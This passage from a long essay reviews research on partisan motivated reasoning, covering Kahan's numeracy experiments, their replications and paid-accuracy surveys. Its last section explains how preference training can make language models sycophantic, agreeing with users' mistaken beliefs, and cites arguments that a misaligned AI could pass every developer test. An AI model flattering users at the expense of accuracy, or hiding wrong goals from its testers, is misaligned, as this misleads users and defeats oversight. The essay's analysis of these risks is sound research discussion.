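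Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped. In this version, 25% of users improved compared with 16% of non-users, so the cream appeared to help, but either shortcut would lead participants to conclude that it did harm.

Everyone else got the same numbers, presented as data about crime. The rows were cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns and cities that had not, and the columns were the number of cities where crime fell and the number where it rose. Again there were two versions.

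| Heading over 223 and 107 | What the shortcuts suggest | What the data show | Who dislikes the shortcut's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime fell | The ban reduces crime | The ban increases crime | Conservative Republicans |
| Crime rose | The ban increases crime | The ban reduces crime | Liberal Democrats |

Suppose a liberal who is good at arithmetic sees 223 under "crime fell". The ban seems to work, as she expected, so she answers without calculating further. A conservative with the same ability dislikes that answer, calculates the proportions and finds that the ban made things worse. If they get the other version, the liberal does the calculation and the conservative stops early. Participants who are poor at arithmetic may dislike the quick answer just as much, but they are less able to find the right one. Kahan and colleagues therefore expected the most numerate partisans to disagree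 most.

Overall, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer, which is worse than chance. Even the more numerate half of the sample got the skin cream problem right only 48% of the time. The most numerate tenth, who had answered at least seven of nine numeracy questions correctly, got the skin cream problem right 75% of the time but the gun ban problem only 57% of the time.

Kahan and colleagues then used a statistical model to compare people with three and seven correct answers on the numeracy test. Among the less numerate, partisans whose side the gun data supported were 25 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than partisans whose side the data contradicted. Among the more numerate, the difference was 45 points. Partisans did not differ meaningfully on the skin cream question at either level.

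Numeracy helped when the correct answer fit a person's politics. A highly numerate Democrat was 32 points more likely than a less numerate one to see that the ban had reduced crime, and a highly numerate Republican was 21 points more likely to see that it had increased crime. When the correct answer went against their politics, the advantages were only 11 and 3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Kahan and colleagues point out that less numerate partisans can't simply have picked the answer that favored their side without looking at the numbers. If they had, they would have done as well as highly numerate partisans whenever that answer was correct.

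The central result is uncertain. The gap was 20 points larger among numerate people, with a margin of error of 16 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 36. The study showed much more clearly that partisans of both kinds were biased, though many readers took it as strong evidence that clever people are the worst partisans.

Kahan and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that participants of average politics and numeracy were 26 points more likely to answer correctly when the data showed the ban increasing crime than when they showed it reducing crime. The researchers suggested that many people, whatever their politics, already expected such a ban to fail. If so, an expectation with no obvious connection to party affected answers about as much as party did among the less numerate.

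The experiment combines three claims, some of which could be true even if others are false: that political groups judge the same evidence differently, that their identity causes the difference, and that reasoning skill makes it larger.

### Reading the same numbers differently

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the task with 2,355 people from AmeriSpeak, a panel recruited by random sampling to represent the US population. Each participant read about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation, with the same four numbers Kahan used. People were 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics (plausible range about 5 to 13.5 points).

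This nine-point bias is much smaller than the 25 and 45 points in the earlier experiment. The two studies define their groups differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the smaller estimate comes from a larger sample and a wider range of topics. A nine-point bias is still important because, in a close dispute, it could decide which side most people think the evidence supports.

Even this bias doesn't always appear. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), Maguire, Persson and colleagues gave 1,114 people tables on subjects including masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans performed almost identically on all of them. On some subjects, participants in general found one version of the table much easier than the other, possibly because people of both parties expected the same answer. Americans were fighting bitterly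 over masks and vaccines at the time, so a political dispute is evidently not enough to make partisans misread a table.

### Loyalty or expectation

Confirmation bias could produce this partisan difference even without group loyalty. In 2021, Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand raised the same objection about skilled reasoners, suggesting that they might rely more heavily on what they already believe about an issue, rather than on what their group wants them to believe.

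People can check surprising results more carefully without having any loyalty to the answer they expect. For example, a bookkeeper who expects a shop to have taken about $2,000 in a day may accept a total of $1,980 but recheck one of $19,800. Rechecking helps more if she is good at addition, so a skilled bookkeeper corrects surprising mistakes but overlooks unsurprising ones, as Kahan's numerate partisans seemed to do. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) also questions whether the effect would support identity protection even if it were real.

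Kahan would reply that the liberal's expectation came from her loyalty. That may well be true, but the table experiment can't show it, because Kahan and colleagues compared participants by their politics and did not separately record their beliefs about gun bans.

Stagnaro and colleagues measured prior beliefs and found that people were about 6 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer matched what they already believed. But controlling for those beliefs reduced the effect of political identity only from 9.3 points to 8.1, so they explain little of the partisan difference in this sample.

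Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, reached a different result with 1,000 people from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Numeracy increased participants' bias towards their prior beliefs about both the skin cream and the gun ban, but did not increase bias towards their political side. Before seeing any data, 57% of those given the skin cream problem leaned towards thinking a new cream would make a rash worse, and 38% leaned the other way. People's views on a rash cream don't put their friendships at risk, so this looks like strong support for Tappin and his colleagues.

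There are reasons to be careful with this result, however. Yu and Opfer had not planned this analysis, and they registered their study's design only after they had collected and analysed data from 429 participants. On the skin cream problem, participants answered correctly 37% of the time when the data supported their beliefs and 61% of the time when the data contradicted them, the reverse of what one would expect from people protecting their beliefs. Political outlook was only weakly related to opinions about gun control, which surprised Yu and Opfer. Stagnaro and colleagues, with a more representative sample, found no sign that numeracy strengthened the influence of prior beliefs.

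Druckman and McGrath's point about credibility is weaker here than against the climate survey, because participants had to say what a table showed, which they could do without trusting whoever compiled it. Some may still have answered a slightly different question, whether gun bans reduce crime in the real world. A person who distrusts a study, or who thinks one table shouldn't overturn everything else she has read, also has little reason to spend long on its arithmetic.

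So the partisan difference probably reflects more than what people already believe about the issue, but that doesn't show that fear of losing friends causes it. Researchers can randomly assign which table people see but not which political party they belong to, and a person's party comes with particular newspapers, feelings about guns and ideas about whom to trust. The experiments also didn't change what anyone's friends would think of a wrong answer.

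### Whether skill widens the gap

Stagnaro and colleagues found that more numerate participants were more accurate, and that the improvement was virtually identical whether the correct answer suited their politics or not (coefficients of 0.111 and 0.110). If numerate people used their skill mainly to defend their side, it should have helped them much less when the correct answer was unwelcome.

On gun control, the subject of the original experiment, their results even leaned the other way.

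| Partisan gap on the gun problem | Less numerate | More numerate |
|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues | 25 points | 45 points |
| Stagnaro and colleagues | 19 points | 2 points |

Kahan and colleagues compared people with three and seven correct answers on the numeracy test, whereas Stagnaro and colleagues divided their sample at the median, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Because Stagnaro and colleagues covered five topics, fewer than 500 people answered about guns, and the difference between their two gun figures could be due to chance. Skill seemed to widen the gap only on taxation, and that result could also be due to chance. Their much firmer finding is that skill had no detectable effect on bias across all five topics.

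Kahan and his co-author Ellen Peters had already defended their result against earlier failures to replicate it. In a 2017 paper on "rumors" of nonreplication, they argued that researchers needed large samples of typical Americans, and that other teams had used small samples of whoever was available. A guest post on the Cultural Cognition Project's blog questioned whether the failure reported by Ballarini and Sloman was a convincing replication, since the two had been testing a way to reduce bias.

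Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to answer that defence. They consulted one of the original authors, who agreed that the AmeriSpeak panel was representative enough, and they preregistered their plans. Tappin and Rand were not neutral, since they had helped write the critique about prior beliefs. But preregistration left them little room to choose a convenient analysis afterwards, and the results did not favour the alternative they had proposed either.

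They also reviewed ten earlier attempts by other researchers and classed one as a success, six as failures and three as mixed. *I'll See It When I Believe It* (Nurse and Grant, 2019), the one success, used data on climate risk with an Australian sample. Four of the other nine share two authors, Daniel Västfjäll and Gustav Tinghög, so the ten attempts are not fully independent.

The tally also depends on what counts as a replication. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning in a Western European Sample*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) say they reproduced the motivated numeracy effect but did not find more polarization among highly numerate people. Stagnaro and colleagues count this as a failed replication. That seems right here, because greater polarization among the highly numerate is what distinguishes Kahan's prediction from a bias that affects everyone equally.

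The largest of these attempts, *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson and colleagues, 2021), had 3,000 participants. Yu and Opfer report that it found no general tendency for numeracy to increase political bias. When they analysed their own data in the same way, they found one statistically significant effect, and it contradicted Kahan. Among participants given data showing that the gun ban increased crime, numeracy helped conservatives less than it helped liberals, even though conservatives would be expected to prefer the correct answer.

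*Motivated reasoning about climate change* (2024) separates the size of people's errors from their tendency to err towards their own attitude. More numerate participants made smaller errors, but their attitudes influenced the direction of those errors as much as anyone else's. The paper also raises the possibility that people use numerical skill both to judge evidence fairly and to rationalize what they already believe, with the balance depending on the situation. If so, skill could make some people more biased even though the average effect is zero. But anyone who defends Kahan's prediction this way has to specify beforehand which situations lead people to use their skill in each way, or the prediction will fit any result.

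On present evidence, skill does not generally widen the gap. This weakens one of Kahan's arguments for calling identity protection rational. In the motivated numeracy paper, Kahan and colleagues reasoned that if distorting evidence serves people's interests, the best reasoners should do it most, and they presented their results as confirmation. The barber still has the same incentive to agree with his customers, but the behaviour of skilled reasoners is no longer reliable evidence that people are responding to that incentive.

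It also changes what education can be expected to achieve. Kahan and colleagues doubted that teaching people to reason better would end disputes over science, and feared that the best reasoners would only become more partisan. If Stagnaro and colleagues are right, better arithmetic would help both Democrats and Republicans read unwelcome data correctly, though a gap of about nine points would remain between them until both were getting nearly everything right. Clearer presentation may help in the same way. When Yu and Opfer drew each row of the table as a line of the same length, coloured to show the proportion of good and bad outcomes, the share of correct answers rose from 43% to 56%. The lines helped about as much with the gun ban as with the skin cream.

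## What happens when error is given a price

Caplan's demand curve predicts that people's beliefs will become less biased when being wrong costs them money. Researchers test this by asking Democrats and Republicans factual questions that the two parties usually answer differently. They promise a randomly chosen group of participants a small sum for each correct answer. If the paid partisans disagree less than the unpaid ones, the money has reduced their disagreement.

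Partisans often disagree about economic facts. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) note in *You Cannot be Serious* that American unemployment fell from 7.1% in 1980 to 5.5% in 1988, at the end of the Republican Ronald Reagan's presidency. In a national survey that asked about the change, more than 80% of strong Republicans said unemployment had improved, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. In 1996, under the Democrat Bill Clinton, Republicans were less likely than Democrats to acknowledge that the budget deficit had shrunk (25% against 39%).

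Most partisan gaps are smaller than the one over unemployment. *Partisan Bias in Surveys* (Bullock and Lenz, 2019) describes a review of factual questions in American election surveys from 1988 to 2008, in which Republicans' and Democrats' answers differed by an average of 15 percentage points. The gaps are much larger on sensational questions. In a 2010 poll, 57% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats said they believed Barack Obama was a Muslim.

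### A dollar for each correct answer

Prior and his co-authors ran their experiment twice on nationally representative samples, with 618 people in autumn 2004 and 1,511 in spring 2008. Participants estimated figures such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the share of Americans without health insurance. A time limit on each question discouraged them from looking up the answers. Some participants earned money for each correct answer, $1 in 2004 and $2 in 2008.

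George W. Bush, a Republican, was president in both years, so answers that overstated how well the economy was doing favored Republicans, and answers that understated it favored Democrats. The researchers called an error congenial if it favored the participant's own party. They measured bias as the share of congenial errors minus the share of uncongenial ones, since people who are merely ignorant should make both kinds about equally often.

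| | Congenial errors | Correct answers | Uncongenial errors | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid | 39.6% | 32.3% | 28.1% | 11.5 points |
| Paid | 34.8% | 36.5% | 28.7% | 6.1 points |

Payment reduced the bias by 5.4 points, or almost half. The standard error is 2.6 points, so the true reduction could plausibly be close to zero or as high as ten points.

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) got similar results with even smaller sums in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs*. Their first experiment was part of a 2008 election survey, and each correct answer earned participants a lottery entry worth about 17 cents on average. In the second, in 2012, Mechanical Turk workers earned between 10 cents and $1 per correct answer. The questions covered the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan as well as the economy. According to Prior and colleagues, payment reduced the gap between the parties by slightly more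 than half. Because the two teams used different questions and samples, their similar results are unlikely to be a coincidence.

### Disagreements that a dollar hardly moves

Later experiments were less encouraging. Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, let participants choose a news story to read before they answered each question. In its summary of the experiment, Polarization Research Lab reports that participants who earned 50 cents per correct answer responded only marginally differently from those who earned nothing, and chose much the same news sources. The lab adds that 50 cents may have been too little.

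*Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment* applies the same design to COVID-19. In July 2020, 1,447 American partisans from YouGov's online survey panel answered five questions about the virus, such as whether scientists generally agreed that hydroxychloroquine could treat it. Before each question they picked one of five stories: one from a left-leaning outlet, one from Fox News or Breitbart, two from mainstream outlets and one from a public health expert. Among unpaid participants, the share who answered correctly differed between the parties by an average of 29 points. Offering 25 cents raised correct answers by one point, which could be chance, and offering $1 raised them by three. On topics such as climate change, gun control and voter fraud, where the parties were 32 points apart, payment raised correct answers by four or five points.

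Payment had raised correct answers by only about four points in the first team's experiments too, so these figures conflict with the earlier ones less than they appear to. Money seems to have improved a similar number of answers each time, but this closed a smaller share of the gap in the later studies, mainly because they asked about subjects on which the parties were much further apart. The comparison is loose because the studies measure the gap differently.

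The choice of news story may also explain why payment did so little. Republicans were 34 points more likely than Democrats to pick a right-leaning outlet. A reader who trusts Fox News and answers from its story is doing her best to earn the dollar. Payment doesn't give her a reason to reconsider which outlets are reliable. Some of the partisan stories also left out the fact she would be asked about.

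PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias* summarises the political scientist Matthew Graham's review of two decades of research on whether people report more partisan beliefs than they hold. A quarter is well below the half that the first experiments suggested, and it means that cheerleading does not explain most of the disagreement.

### What the money changes

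Suppose a Republican in 1996 says that the budget deficit rose under Clinton, but when an experimenter offers him a dollar for the right answer, he says it fell. He may have known all along that it fell and given his first answer to support his side, which researchers call expressive responding, or cheerleading. He may never have thought about the question until the experimenter offered him money. Or he may still believe that the deficit rose but expect the experimenter to mark that answer wrong. His two answers alone don't show which explanation is right, and the same would be true of a language model that changed its answer to please someone.

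Caplan's theory depends on the second explanation, in which the prospect of a reward makes the man think more carefully. If he knew the truth throughout, only his words were biased, which fits Brennan and Lomasky's theory of expressive voting better than Caplan's theory of belief. If he was guessing what the examiner wanted, his belief never changed.

Suppose a cheerleader enjoys saying the deficit rose as much as he would enjoy finding 10 cents, though he privately thinks there is a 70% chance it fell and a 30% chance it rose. If a correct answer pays a dollar, "fell" earns him 70 cents on average. "Rose" earns him an average of 30 cents plus 10 cents' worth of pleasure, so he says "fell". If a correct answer pays only 10 cents, "fell" earns him 7 cents on average and "rose" is worth 13, so he says "rose". He switches to "fell" when the reward passes 25 cents.

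Another man has no idea what happened to the deficit and thinks it equally likely to have risen, fallen or stayed the same. Every answer has the same chance of winning, so whatever the reward, he may as well give the one he enjoys. His answer will look partisan, but he isn't hiding a different belief. To get him to admit he doesn't know, the experimenter has to pay for "don't know" as well. If that answer pays 50 cents, he will choose it over "rose", which is worth 43 cents to him, while the better-informed man will still say "fell".

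In their second experiment, Bullock and colleagues paid participants for answering "don't know", and the gap between the parties shrank further. Bullock called the effect enormous in an interview with Northwestern University's Institute for Policy Research, *How Does Partisanship Shape Voters’ Perception of the Facts?*. He said that if people get the slightest encouragement to admit ignorance, "the partisan gap collapses".

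This is awkward for Caplan, who used voters' certainty to show that they are not just rationally ignorant. Someone who was 90% sure that the deficit rose would expect to earn 90 cents on average by saying so, and would turn down 50 cents for "don't know". People who take the 50 cents are therefore not certain when they answer. Caplan could reply that they were certain until the offer made them stop and think, which is how he expects people to react to a price. But it would be surprising if certainty disappeared so easily, and it is simpler to suppose that many of them had been guessing.

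Guessing can produce a partisan gap even when everyone tries to be accurate. Bullock and Lenz imagine people who must say how inflation changed under Reagan and can remember only that he was a Republican. Those who think Republicans govern well will guess that it fell, and those who think Republicans govern badly will guess that it rose. Paying these people for correct answers will not change what they say, because they are already giving their best guess. A gap that remains after people are paid is therefore not necessarily a sign of motivated reasoning.

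The 2008 experiment by Prior and colleagues raises a different problem for the theory that people are biased because they lose nothing by being wrong. A third of the participants got a short message instead of money, saying that the questions had right and wrong answers and that it was really important to answer as accurately as they could. Bias fell from 9.9 points to 3.4 with the message and to 3.8 with the $2 reward. Nobody lost anything by ignoring the message, so a higher penalty for error can't explain why it worked. Perhaps partisans usually treat such questions as a chance to root for their side, and being told that someone wants the facts is enough to change that.

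But the message didn't help people find the right answer. Congenial errors fell by 3.4 points, while uncongenial errors rose by 3.2 and correct answers by only 0.2. People who knew the truth and were only cheering for their side would have reported it once they stopped. These participants seem instead to have distrusted their first answer and overcorrected. The changes are small enough to be due to chance, so they only hint that ignorance matters as well as cheering.

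The evidence of cheering is better among people who follow politics. Without a reward or a message, participants with more political knowledge gave more biased answers, but with either incentive that relationship disappeared. Incentives made no difference to participants who knew little. This suggests that well-informed partisans' view of the economy is no more distorted than other people's, and that they know enough to answer accurately when they want to. It is also another reason to doubt that the best reasoners are the most biased, since some of their apparent bias may be in what they choose to report rather than in what they believe.

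The clearest test of cheering uses a question that requires no knowledge. Just after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, the political scientists Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans two unlabelled photographs of crowds, one from his inauguration and one from Obama's in 2009, and asked some of them which contained more people. Obama's crowd was plainly larger, but about 15% of Trump's voters chose the photograph of Trump's, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters. They are unlikely to have seen more people in the emptier picture. Most probably recognised the photographs from news coverage of the dispute over crowd size, and answered to show support for Trump. The other 85% of Trump's voters did not choose his photograph, even though nobody paid them to be accurate.

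People who said that the 2020 presidential election was stolen from Trump appear to have been more sincere. Graham and Omer Yair tried several ways of uncovering private doubts, including direct appeals for honesty and a list experiment, in which participants report only how many statements on a list they agree with, so that nobody can tell which ones. They found little sign that Republicans who endorsed the claim privately rejected it. Hardly anyone can check a national vote count the way anyone can count the people in a photograph, so a Republican who trusts Trump has little direct evidence to contradict him.

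Other researchers varied the social motive as well as the financial one. In four experiments with 3,364 Americans, they paid some participants for correctly judging whether political headlines were true. This reduced partisan bias by about 30%, mainly because participants became more willing to accept true headlines that favoured the other party. When the researchers instead paid people to identify headlines that their political allies would like, accuracy fell. So thinking about what allies want to hear can make people judge facts less accurately, as Kahan would expect. But participants had been told to consider their allies' tastes, so the experiment doesn't show how often people do so unprompted.

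When participants are paid for correct answers, the possibility that they are only guessing what the examiner will accept is hardest to rule out for questions about the past. A Republican can know the official unemployment figures and think them false. Forecasts avoid part of this difficulty, because nobody yet has the answer. When researchers offered rewards for accurate forecasts of inflation, the partisan gap in expectations shrank by about 70%, and the parties' average forecasts no longer differed significantly. Participants could still have guessed what the government would report rather than given their own view. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that rewards do more than make people give the answer they think the examiner wants.

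### Kahan's objection to paid answers

Bullock and colleagues concluded that the gap in factual beliefs between the parties "may be more illusory than real". Kahan thinks instead that the paid answers are the artificial ones. Nobody pays a voter for holding correct beliefs about climate change or handguns, so in his view an experimenter who offers her a dollar creates a motive that she never has in political life.

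He also criticises how researchers have tested the effect of payment. Quizzes test what people remember or can guess, but his theory is about how much weight they give to new evidence. And people on Mechanical Turk, who work for very low pay and sometimes lie about themselves to qualify for more tasks, may be unusually ready to say whatever they think a researcher will count as correct. The objection about Mechanical Turk doesn't apply to the 2004 and 2008 experiments, which used representative national samples.

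Kahan considers an experiment by Kabir Khanna and Gaurav Sood the strongest of the group, although they too recruited on Mechanical Turk. They used his own problem about gun bans and found that payment made numerate participants less likely to give politically biased answers. He thinks it plausible that studies of the general public would confirm this. Even then, he would conclude only that money can switch people from protecting their identity to finding out the facts, which they already do at work or when looking after their children.

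Paying for accuracy does not make people weigh evidence perfectly. In another experiment, researchers offered small rewards and compared how far political facts shifted people's beliefs with the shift Bayes' theorem required. On average, participants moved about 73% as far as they should have. They gave full weight to evidence that agreed with what they already thought, and too little to evidence that didn't. But they did not move further apart, whereas readers in Kahan's model would if they gave unwelcome evidence no weight.

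Kahan is right that a paid answer doesn't describe how someone thinks in the voting booth, but that doesn't make the answer illusory. In a comment on Caplan's Econlib post about Kahan, Peter Gerdes argued that paid answers reveal real dispositions that people seldom have occasion to use. He suggested that they might show how someone who doubts global warming would behave if he had to set the price of flood insurance. This fits easily with Caplan's theory, in which unpaid and paid answers are two points on the same demand curve and neither is more genuine than the other.

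Kahan's objection is also less persuasive if the unpaid participants were cheerleading. A survey answer doesn't change policy, and friends don't see it, so someone who gives a false answer to support their party may still vote on what they privately know. Prior and his co-authors point out that people can use inconvenient facts to form their political preferences even if they won't admit those facts to an interviewer. They leave open whether people do this or ignore such facts when they vote.

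### When being wrong is dangerous

Partisan beliefs sometimes affect how people spend their own money. The same paper cites research by Alan Gerber and Gregory Huber, who found that supporters of the winning party become more optimistic about the economy after an election and plan to spend more. Consumption then rises in areas where many of them live. We would not expect people to spend more if they were only cheering for their party. The extra spending doesn't prove bias, though, since a voter may have good reason to think her party's policies will leave her better off.

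A dollar is a small incentive, and a larger one may work better. Peterson acknowledged in PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* that partisan divisions might shrink more on subjects where being wrong has serious consequences. But Democrats and Republicans disagreed almost as much about COVID-19 as about immigration, though they should have disagreed less about the virus if people think more carefully when their lives are at risk.

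The July 2020 survey is a weaker test than it seems, because not every false belief about a dangerous disease is dangerous. Two of the questions were whether several countries in Western Europe had suffered more COVID-19 deaths per head than the United States and whether the virus had been made in a Chinese laboratory. A person could get both wrong and still take the same precautions. Only a few answers, such as those about treatment, could plausibly have affected anyone's health, so for most questions the private cost of error was still about a dollar.

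Iyengar described the survey in a talk advertised by the Shorenstein Center (2021), a media research centre at Harvard. The parties' disagreement was smaller among people who worried about catching the virus, which fits the idea that people become more careful when they feel at risk. But people's beliefs could also have caused their worry, since a Republican who already accepted the official account would have had more reason to worry. The disagreement was larger among the elderly, who were in the most danger. Age is a better measure of real risk than worry is, so this result counts against the theory that people form their beliefs more carefully when mistakes could harm them.

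Vaccination is a much harder test, because a mistake could kill the person who made it. In September 2021, the health research organisation KFF found that 90% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans had received at least one dose. Suppose, with invented but not outlandish figures, that an unvaccinated 70-year-old had a 1% chance of dying of COVID-19 over the following year, and that vaccination would have cut that risk by 90%. If she valued her life at $10 million, roughly the value American regulators use, refusing the vaccine cost her $90,000. For a healthy 25-year-old whose risk was 1 in 20,000, the same calculation gives $450. Both sums are far larger than the fraction of a cent that a careless vote costs a selfish voter.

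Some partisans seem to have died because of mistaken beliefs about Covid vaccines. Jacob Wallace and two colleagues linked voter registrations to the deaths of about 538,000 people in Florida and Ohio between March 2020 and December 2021. They then calculated excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years. Before all adults could get a vaccine, the two parties' excess death rates did not clearly differ. Afterwards the rate was 43% higher among registered Republicans than registered Democrats. The gap was widest in counties where fewer people had been vaccinated, and it came mainly from Ohio. The researchers didn't know which of the dead had been vaccinated, and Republicans may have differed in other ways, such as how often they wore masks or avoided crowds. But health differences from before the pandemic can't easily explain a gap that opened only once vaccines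 were available.

One defence of Caplan is that people who refused the vaccine had misjudged the price. A woman who thinks the virus is no worse than flu, and that the vaccine is risky, sees nothing to lose by refusing. Like the believer in Friedman's example of hell, she judges the danger by the belief in question. The defence works, but it makes the theory much weaker, because if only the perceived price matters, Caplan's defenders can explain any costly error by saying that the person didn't notice the cost. To avoid this, they would have to measure perceived danger separately from the belief and show that the belief responds to it.

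Fear of losing friends may have outweighed the risk of dying for a few people whose livelihoods depended on their neighbours. Kahan's followers could offer the same explanation for others who refused the vaccine, but it is a poor one for most of them, because vaccination is easy to keep secret. The barber in South Carolina could have driven to a pharmacy in the next county and told his customers nothing. The risk of upsetting them gave him a reason to keep quiet about the vaccine but little reason to refuse it, unless he had come to share their beliefs.

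He may have formed that belief before it became so dangerous. In the spring of 2020 there was no vaccine to refuse, and an opinion about how serious the virus was had mostly social consequences for a healthy man. By 2021 the same opinion could kill him, but he had spent a year reading sources that supported it and talking to people who shared it. Caplan's demand curve does not include how long someone has held a belief. If beliefs are harder to give up than to adopt, people may continue to hold one long after it has become more harmful to them.

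Ignorance can explain much of this as well. Few people can judge a clinical trial for themselves, and those who relied on different sources heard different things about the vaccine. Democrats and Republicans read tables of data on masks and vaccines about equally well. They probably had less trouble interpreting figures than deciding whose figures to trust, and being in danger does not help anyone work out which source is right.

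The danger did influence people's choices to some extent. Vaccination rates rose steeply with age, as did the risk of dying, and more than half of Republicans accepted a vaccine that many of their party's commentators disparaged. This pattern fits Caplan's demand curve, but it is not conclusive, because older people also became eligible earlier and saw their doctors more often. The deaths do show that people don't reliably correct their political beliefs when those beliefs put their own lives at risk.

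## How training on human approval rewards congenial answers

People can hold on to a false political belief even when it endangers their lives. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect machines to do better, because training corrects a machine's mistakes about the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this argument in *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone. If an AI has a wrong belief, he writes, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions", and training adjusts the system until it predicts better. Nothing comparable corrects its values, because an AI with the wrong goal can pass every test its developers set if it behaves in those tests as it would with the right goal.

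His colleague Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, draws the same contrast. Many different tasks teach a system the same lessons about thinking accurately, but accurate thinking serves almost any goal, so it doesn't pull the system towards the goals its developers intended. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, also sets out the opposite case, that an AI's good values carry over to new situations better than its abilities do. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise the AI.

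Yudkowsky and Soares worry about an AI's values and assume that training will make its beliefs accurate. That is reasonable for beliefs about whether a bridge will stand or a program will run, but less clearly so for beliefs that no outcome ever tests. Suppose the woman with the washing machine asks a chatbot whether a tariff would make her country richer, and it wrongly says yes. If she is rating answers for the developer, the only consequence is that she likes this one. The chatbot is then in much the same position as the barber in South Carolina, who loses nothing by being wrong but would lose a good deal by disagreeing.

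Caplan's voters reason well about their own purchases and still get tariffs wrong. One argument that a model would do better is that beliefs are connected. A model that misunderstands trade should also make mistakes about prices and wages, which training can correct, and habits of reasoning that work on checkable questions should carry over to other questions. Whether a model resembles Caplan's voters depends on what its training rewards.

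### From predicting text to pleasing raters

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in enormous collections of writing, adjusting it whenever it predicts wrongly. This rewards knowledge, because a model that has learned the capital of France will predict an encyclopedia better. But it also rewards predicting people's mistakes, because the goal is to match what they write. If everyone on a forum thinks tariffs create wealth, the best prediction is that the next poster will say so too.

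At this stage the model doesn't reliably answer questions. Timoneda (2026) explains in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that if someone asks it for the capital of France, it may continue with a question about the capital of Germany. Developers therefore train it on prompts paired with good answers, and a few thousand pairs are enough to teach it to answer.

Preference training comes next. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes four to nine answers to the same prompt and raters rank them from best to worst. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI collected rankings for 33,000 prompts. Raters follow the developer's written guidelines but also rely on their own judgment of what a good answer is.

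People can't rate every answer a model will ever write, so developers train a reward model to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer a score, r, and treats the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as

P(A preferred) = sigmoid(rA − rB), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t).

An answer's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%.

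Finally, developers adjust the language model so that it writes higher-scoring answers. They subtract a penalty from the score as the model moves away from its starting point, because a model trained on the score alone could drift into strange text that the reward model wrongly rates highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the exact solution to an idealised version of this problem. Training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/w), where r is the answer's score and w is the weight of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. A large w keeps the model close to its starting point.

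Preference training does not require anyone to check answers against the facts. A mistake lowers an answer's score only if raters notice it, and if they share the mistake, they give the correct answer a lower score.

### How a majority's mistake grows

Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of raters wrongly believe a tariff on washing machines makes the country richer. All the raters compare an answer that agrees with this belief and one that corrects it. Those who hold the belief prefer the congenial answer 80% of the time. The other 30% know better but still prefer it 40% of the time, perhaps because it is friendlier. The congenial answer then wins 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% = 68% of comparisons.

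To predict that raters prefer the congenial answer about 68% of the time, the reward model must score it about 0.75 higher, because sigmoid(0.75) is roughly 0.68. Before preference training, the language model gave the congenial answer 20% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4. With a penalty weight of 0.5, training multiplies those odds by e^(0.75/0.5), or about 4.5, so the model now gives the congenial answer about 53% of the time.

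| Penalty weight | Odds of the congenial answer multiplied by | Share of congenial answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 20% |
| 1 | 2.1 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 53% |
| 0.25 | 20 | 84% |
| 0.1 | about 1,900 | 99.8% |

The raters split 68 to 32, but a model trained with a light penalty gives the majority's preferred answer almost every time. Training can therefore amplify a bias even if every rater is honest and no developer wants that result.

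The model's starting point matters as much as the penalty. If the model had at first given the congenial answer only 1% of the time, the same training would have raised that to just over 4%. Shapira and colleagues note more generally that a model barely shifts if it is already confident of the facts, whatever the user thinks. Answers about trivia that every encyclopedia gets right are therefore fairly safe from this effect, while answers to questions on which the training data was full of conflicting claims are more exposed.

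Their analysis also shows that training doesn't always favour the kind of answer that wins most comparisons. For example, the congenial answer might beat each of nine dull corrections 60% of the time, but beat a tenth only 1% of the time because that correction explains the mistake so clearly. The congenial answer would still win 54% of all comparisons, but the corrections would score slightly higher on average because the clear one is so far ahead. Training would then favour correcting the user, mostly in the words of the tenth correction. A model can therefore learn to contradict people who share a misconception if some of its explanations persuade them.

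### What the reward models prefer

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Shapira and colleagues report that Mrinank Sharma and colleagues studied its source in 2023 and found that raters were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for its truthfulness and other qualities.

Raters might reward agreement for two reasons. They may find it kinder or more supportive without sharing the user's belief, or they may share the belief and prefer answers that agree with them. If the second reason is important, sycophancy should be worst when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but did not test it.

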